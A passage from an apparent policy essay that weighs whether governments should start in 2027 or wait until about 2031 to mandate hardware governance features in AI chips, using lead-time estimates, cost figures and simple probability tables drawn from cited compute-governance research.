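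Retrofits would probably do less to reduce the pressure for new chips, because someone has to keep checking the seals and each side in a treaty has to let the other side's inspectors into its data centres. Tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for these visits, so governments that dislike being inspected would have a reason to keep paying for the next stage.

The United States' rule on locating mobile phones set deadlines for rough and precise location at the same time, so carriers could not assume that rough location would be enough. A chip law could likewise set a deadline for the hardware stage when it requires the software, and choose a date that fits the chip design cycle.

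Under the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, the study of stronger mechanisms would be due in December 2028, too late to add a large new function to chips that go on sale in 2030. Even if the Commerce Department required such a function as soon as it received the study, chips with it would go on sale around the end of 2031 and reach 90% coverage between mid-2034 and the end of 2036.

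## Whether long timelines favour an early start

Long timelines favour an early start only if governments would lose leverage over chipmakers by waiting. Governments can make chipmakers comply because a few firms in allied countries design and make nearly all AI chips. If governments could impose the same requirement as easily in 2031 as in 2027, an early start would help most when the need is likely to come in the mid-2030s, and long timelines would weaken the case for starting early. If their leverage is likely to fade by the early 2030s, and a feature introduced before then would stay in chips afterwards, long timelines strengthen that case.

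### What an early start would commit a government to

Starting early could mean paying for research, agreeing standards and reserving space in new chips, or passing a mandate. These differ greatly in cost and in how easily a government can change its mind:

| Investment | Cost | What it gains | What a government can't easily undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and attack testing | $10–100 million in total, on Petrie and Aarne's budget | Designs that engineers have built and tried to break | Specialists' time |
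| Standards and reserved design space | Engineers' time and a small part of each chip | A later mandate that doesn't have to wait for a new architecture | A poor standard that firms have already built into products |
| Mandate | About $4 billion a year if the feature adds 1% to prices | The feature in all new chips that the law reaches | Lost customers and lost trust |

The $4 billion is 1% of $400 billion, which is slightly less than Nvidia's yearly revenue at its late-2026 pace. The $4 billion is also forty times the largest research budget in the table.

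Research may be short of people as well as money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that funders announced about $4 million for hardware features in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million in 2025. It also found that most of the problems specific to treaty verification had received little or no work by early 2025. Treaty verification is unusual because chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all cooperate, on a government's orders, to deceive the inspector. The paper suggests running pilots, then having world-class attackers test the results, then manufacturing, so that busy organisations aren't called on too soon. That order saves experts' time but lengthens the lead time, because fewer stages overlap.

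Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) say in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no existing standard covers tamper protection suitable for AI chips, which makes it hard for governments to require such protection in export rules or in their own purchases. CNAS recommended that the US standards agency, NIST, write standards and reference designs that any chipmaker could adopt. Once a standard exists, a government can decide that for its most sensitive work it will buy only chips that meet it. That would create some demand without a mandate, and the government could easily drop the policy.

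Ansari would fund the research now but delay the law. He argues that a law relying on mechanisms that don't yet exist can't be enforced, and that passing one damages regulators' credibility. He also wants countries to start agreeing on chip registries and hardware security specifications immediately. CNAS wanted a government working group to get the features into all export-controlled data-centre chips. Both would start work on research and standards straight away, and they differ mainly over how soon to commit to the mandate.

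### The case for starting early

The main argument for an early start is that a government would see the need for a feature too late to respond. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that, given the lead times, technical research "cannot be purely reactive". With a six-year lead time and two years' warning, a feature would arrive four years after it was needed. The warning could be short even if the need is probably decades away. A government that knew in 2027 that it would need the feature in 2047 could safely wait a decade, but one that merely thought 2047 likely might learn in 2034 that it would need the feature in 2036.

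In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks when governments would lose the ability to restrain AI development, should they ever want to. He gives reasons to expect little warning. There are no clear points of no return, he finds, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. He therefore recommends acting early to keep the option open. But the same uncertainty means nobody can show that 2031 would be too late or that 2027 is early enough.

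Nvidia's location software still covers only a tiny share of chips four years after export controls created the need for it. Nvidia could probably have written the software sooner, so the delay is better evidence about its motivation than about how long the engineering takes.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the features ready for the construction boom of 2025 to 2030 because its chips and sites might still be in use years later. That argument no longer supports a mandate on new designs, which would come too late for the boom, but it still supports retrofits and early decisions about the sites. A data centre's building and power supply can outlast several generations of chips. If the builder includes cameras, lockable racks and a separate network for monitoring equipment, inspectors could still use them in the late 2030s.

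A government can also order the hardware before it has settled the rules, because firmware updates can change them later. In the flexHEG design, updates might be compulsory every three months, and the interval could change. Isolated data centres could take part too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that chips without a permanent connection renew their authorisation periodically, with inspections where necessary.

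Even if a feature goes unused, someone has to guard the signing keys, issue updates and check that the system works. A regulator that has never used the feature may be unprepared to do so, just as most US emergency call centres were not ready to receive callers' locations.

The last argument for starting early is that chip production is concentrated now and may not stay so. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the countries the United States most needs to work with. Barnett calls the concentration an asset that governments should protect, and thinks they would struggle to regain the ability to track new chips once production had spread. Ansari estimates that governments can use this concentration until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

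Ansari's dates are scenarios he sketched without a model. They combine the growth of chip production in countries under export controls with better methods for training across distant sites. Other evidence suggests a longer period. Ansari quotes the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, who says that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Barnett notes that new chip-manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

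### The case for waiting

A government that waits can learn what it needs to regulate. Aarne and Petrie leave open several questions that any mandate has to answer:

- Which chips count as relevant to AI?
- Should consumer graphics cards be exempt?
- At what size does a cluster of chips without the feature need oversight, or a ban?
- What counts as a data centre?

They say the answers depend on policy goals, the technology of the time and the risks from different uses of AI. A government that answers in 2031 will know more about all three.

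Updates only partly solve this problem, because they can change a feature's rules but not its circuits. A counter built to measure training compute would be of little use if the danger came from letting a finished model run for longer, which already makes some models more capable. Ansari finds almost no work on governing that kind of computation. A general-purpose guarantee processor would adapt better than a fixed counter but be more complicated to build and check.

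Early designs may also become obsolete because attackers' tools improve after the chip is made. O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them, are both getting cheaper. Cryptography built into circuits is also a weak point, because if someone breaks it, the owner has to replace the hardware. Petrie's scattered security blocks, for example, check signatures with a method that a large quantum computer could defeat.

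Fast turnover would limit the damage from a bad early design. If computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips installed by the end of 2031 would make up only about 6% of the total three years later. For the same reason, the first chips with a governance feature would be of no use to a government that needed that feature in 2047. By then, an early start would have produced tested designs, experienced manufacturers and a legal requirement that already applied to each new generation of chips. These are valuable, but a government could get much the same benefits by starting in the mid-2030s.

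The drawbacks, meanwhile, begin when the chips go on sale, and they are both operational and political. If a tamper sensor gave one false alarm per chip per century, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have nearly three false alarms a day. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote off-switches. He cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessively strict export controls lead a rival to develop its own chip industry faster. If buyers reacted to a mandate in the same way, starting early would shorten the period of leverage.

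Early benefits could offset some of these costs. Today, a developer may have to hand its model to an outside auditor for evaluation, and the auditor may still be unable to confirm that the developer hasn't changed it since. IFP argues that verification built into chips would solve both problems and so speed the adoption of AI. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring might spare more countries from export controls, which would give chipmakers more customers. They add that regulators would need extremely high confidence before relaxing existing controls, so this benefit would probably come years after the costs.

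The most serious argument for waiting is that control over chips may matter less as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the trend with two functions. A model's performance p depends on the training compute b and on the quality of the algorithms:

p = f_a(b)

The compute a developer can buy depends on the money invested, i, and on hardware prices:

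b = f_h(i)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), so savings from better algorithms and cheaper hardware multiply. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the cost of that ability falls 4.2-fold a year. A model that cost $1 billion to train in 2027 would cost about $180,000 in 2033 and less than $1,000 in 2037. The cost may not fall this steadily for ten years, but threefold is the low end of the estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that Barnett collects, which go up to sixtyfold.

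Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, accept that compute becomes somewhat less governable each year. Like Aarne and Petrie, they think governments can still regulate the most capable models through chips, as long as extra compute keeps improving those models. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, chip features may not be able to meet a need that arises in the 2040s, however early work on them began.

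A treaty limiting training might not stop this trend. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett would therefore also restrict some AI research, which would be harder to verify. Distributed training adds to the problem. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the frontier.

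### If the need comes before the chips

People who expect the need within a few years object that new chips will arrive too late, so the effort should go into software and inspections. They are right that new chips will take longer than that. Petrie and colleagues accept that this objection may prove correct, as may the opposite objection, that the idea is premature. They would keep inspections, whistleblower rewards and financial intelligence in the plan in case flexHEG isn't ready, and they concede that these methods might make flexHEG unnecessary if states trust each other enough.

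Barnett describes a last resort that needs no new technology. Governments could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would also stop the chips' useful work, so he wants governments to develop monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use.

The objection is weaker if the need for governance features lasts. Suppose rival states signed a treaty in 2030 and meant it to run for decades. Inspectors could enforce it at first, and features begun in 2027 could take over part of their work from 2033. If engineers began only when the states signed, inspectors would have to enforce the treaty alone until 2036. Small numbers of chips could help sooner. Petrie and colleagues point out that even prototype quantities of hardware that both sides trust would allow them to evaluate AI models jointly.

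Research on new chips still competes with software for the same security specialists. Someone confident that governance features will be needed by 2030 should assign most of these specialists to software, network monitoring and seals. Someone unsure has reason to keep a smaller team on the chips, especially on physical protection, where the software work helps least.

### Starting in 2027 or in 2031

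The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a feature takes six years from the start of work to wide coverage: one year of research before chip architects can begin, three years to design the chips and bring them into production, and two years for them to make up most of the world's computing power. Six years is close to the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A programme that starts in January 2027 would then be ready in January 2033, and one that starts in January 2031 would be ready in January 2037.

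If the need comes before 2033, neither programme is ready. If it comes in 2037 or later, both are. The choice of start date matters only if the need comes in the four years from 2033 to 2036. The table gives that period a probability of 25% under short timelines, 50% under middling ones and 20% under long ones, and assumes that a need arises eventually. The last two columns show how much likelier the 2027 programme is than the 2031 programme to be ready when the need comes:

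| Timelines | Need before 2033 | Need in 2033–2036 | Need in 2037 or later | Gain if leverage lasts | Gain if waiting loses the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 25% | 5% | 25 points | 30 points |
| Middling | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50 points | 80 points |
| Long | 5% | 20% | 75% | 20 points | 95 points |

If leverage lasts, starting early helps governments with medium timelines most. It helps governments with long timelines least, because they can probably wait until 2031 and still be ready.

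Starting in 2027 puts chips with the feature on sale four years earlier, which would cost buyers roughly $16 billion extra at $4 billion a year. With a 50% chance that the earlier date matters, the early start is worthwhile if having the feature in time is worth more than $32 billion. With a 20% chance, it has to be worth more than $80 billion. Governments that fear a catastrophe would value it above either amount, but those that mainly want to catch smugglers would find $80 billion hard to justify. These figures leave out lost foreign sales, which would raise both amounts.

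The three sets of percentages are arbitrary, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Suppose instead that the need has the same probability, q, of arising in each year. The 2027 start helps if six years pass without the need and it then arises within the next four:

Gain = (1 − q)^6 − (1 − q)^10

The gain is 9 points at 30% a year (an average wait of about three years), peaks at 19 points at 12%, and falls to 10 points at 3% (an average wait of 33 years). When beliefs are spread out in this way, the start date matters much less than it does in the table. Very short and very long timelines again give the smallest gains.

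Both calculations may overstate the gain, because they assume that a government that waits won't act before 2031 whatever happens. If it realised in 2029 that it would need the features in 2036, it could start then and be ready in 2035.

### If waiting loses the leverage

The 2031 programme may fail altogether if governments lose their leverage before its chips go on sale in January 2035. Ansari's pessimistic date for the end of that leverage is three years earlier, and his optimistic date is a year later. The 2027 programme's chips would go on sale in January 2031, before either date.

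In the last column of the table, the 2031 programme never delivers, so the early start also helps whenever the need comes in 2037 or later. Long timelines then give the strongest reason to start early, with a gain of 95 points. If the need has a constant yearly probability q, the gain is (1 − q)^6, which is 83 points at 3% a year and 12 points at 30%.

Both results assume that new chips will still include the early feature after the leverage has gone, which is the weakest step in the argument. Chips sold in 2031 will make up little of the installed base by the 2040s, so the feature will stay widespread only if manufacturers include it in each new generation. If governments can no longer make them do so, starting early may not help with a need that arises much later.

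Let x be the chance that waiting would lose the leverage and that the early feature would nevertheless survive. Then:

Gain = (chance of need in 2033–2036) + x × (chance of need in 2037 or later)

On the table's figures, a government with long timelines gains more from an early start than one with short timelines once x exceeds about 7%, but it gains more than one with middling timelines only if x exceeds two-thirds. A small risk of losing leverage is therefore enough to undermine the view that long timelines mean there is no hurry. The case for an early start is strongest under long timelines only if the loss of leverage and the survival of the feature are both likely.

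The feature might survive because buyers want it for their own security, as IFP hopes, or because the main producing countries, including China, have agreed to it by treaty. Petrie and colleagues admit that a state able to make its own chips could still leave such a treaty gradually by making chips without the feature. Barnett would also try to prolong the leverage itself by allowing chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept verification later, and by steering small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips.

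### Partial coverage and slower growth

Survival also depends on how much coverage a policy needs. Suppose the 2027 programme reaches 85% coverage by the start of 2033, and after that 30% of new computing power comes from makers who leave the feature out. If total computing power doubles every year, coverage falls to about 71% by 2037. If it grows only 1.2-fold a year and no chips retire, coverage falls to about 77%. Either level is enough for location checks on exported American chips but not for a strict limit on training runs. So x is probably small for a strict limit unless China takes part, but could be large for location checks.

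The coverage a policy needs also changes the years in which the start date matters. Chips from the 2027 programme go on sale in January 2031 and those from the 2031 programme in January 2035. At the 2026 growth rate, a policy that needs 50% coverage could begin about nine months later, in the autumn of 2031 or 2035, while one that needs 99% would have to wait until late 2035 or late 2039. The 2027 programme brings either policy forward by four years, but a government with short timelines has more to gain from an early start if its policies can work with partial coverage.

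Even incomplete coverage may be worth something. By January 2032, a year after going on sale, the chips of the 2027 programme would make up about 62% of computing power. The feature might be worth half as much in 2032, while those chips are still spreading, as it is later. In that case, a government with short timelines, which puts 20% of its probability on 2032 and 3% on 2036, would gain about 34 points from the early start instead of 25. A government with long timelines, which puts 2% on 2032 and 6% on 2036, would gain 18 points instead of 20, because the 2031 programme would also provide half its later value in 2036.

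Slower growth in computing power delays the period when the start date matters, and can lengthen it. Suppose every chip lasts six years, and computing power grows 1.5-fold a year while the 2027 programme's chips are spreading but only 1.2-fold a year by the time the later programme's chips go on sale. The first programme would reach 90% coverage in early 2035 and the second at about the start of 2040. The start date would then matter for nearly five years instead of four, but those years would come too late to help most people with short timelines. A slowdown gives people with medium or long timelines more reason to start early, if governments keep their leverage until the late 2030s.

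### What research and reserved space would recover

A government that delays the full programme from 2027 to 2031 can pay for research in the meantime. The mandate can then go straight to the chip architects, which saves the first year. If chipmakers have also agreed on a standard and reserved space for the feature, they might save another year of design, though this is a guess. With both savings, the delayed programme would be ready in January 2035 instead of January 2037.

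If the need is equally likely in each year from 2033 to 2036, this halves the loss from delaying the mandate, from 50 points to 25 under middling timelines and from 20 to 10 under long ones. It would cost a few tens of millions of dollars for research, plus some engineering time, and the government would learn whether the feature worked before requiring anyone to buy it. This helps less if waiting means losing the leverage, because chips from a 2031 mandate would still not go on sale until 2033, after Ansari's pessimistic date.

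Reserving chip space for a governance feature has the nearest deadline, because Nvidia's architects will probably have allocated the silicon of Feynman's successor by about 2028. If nobody has told them by then what the feature would need, the next chance will probably be an architecture that goes on sale in about 2032.
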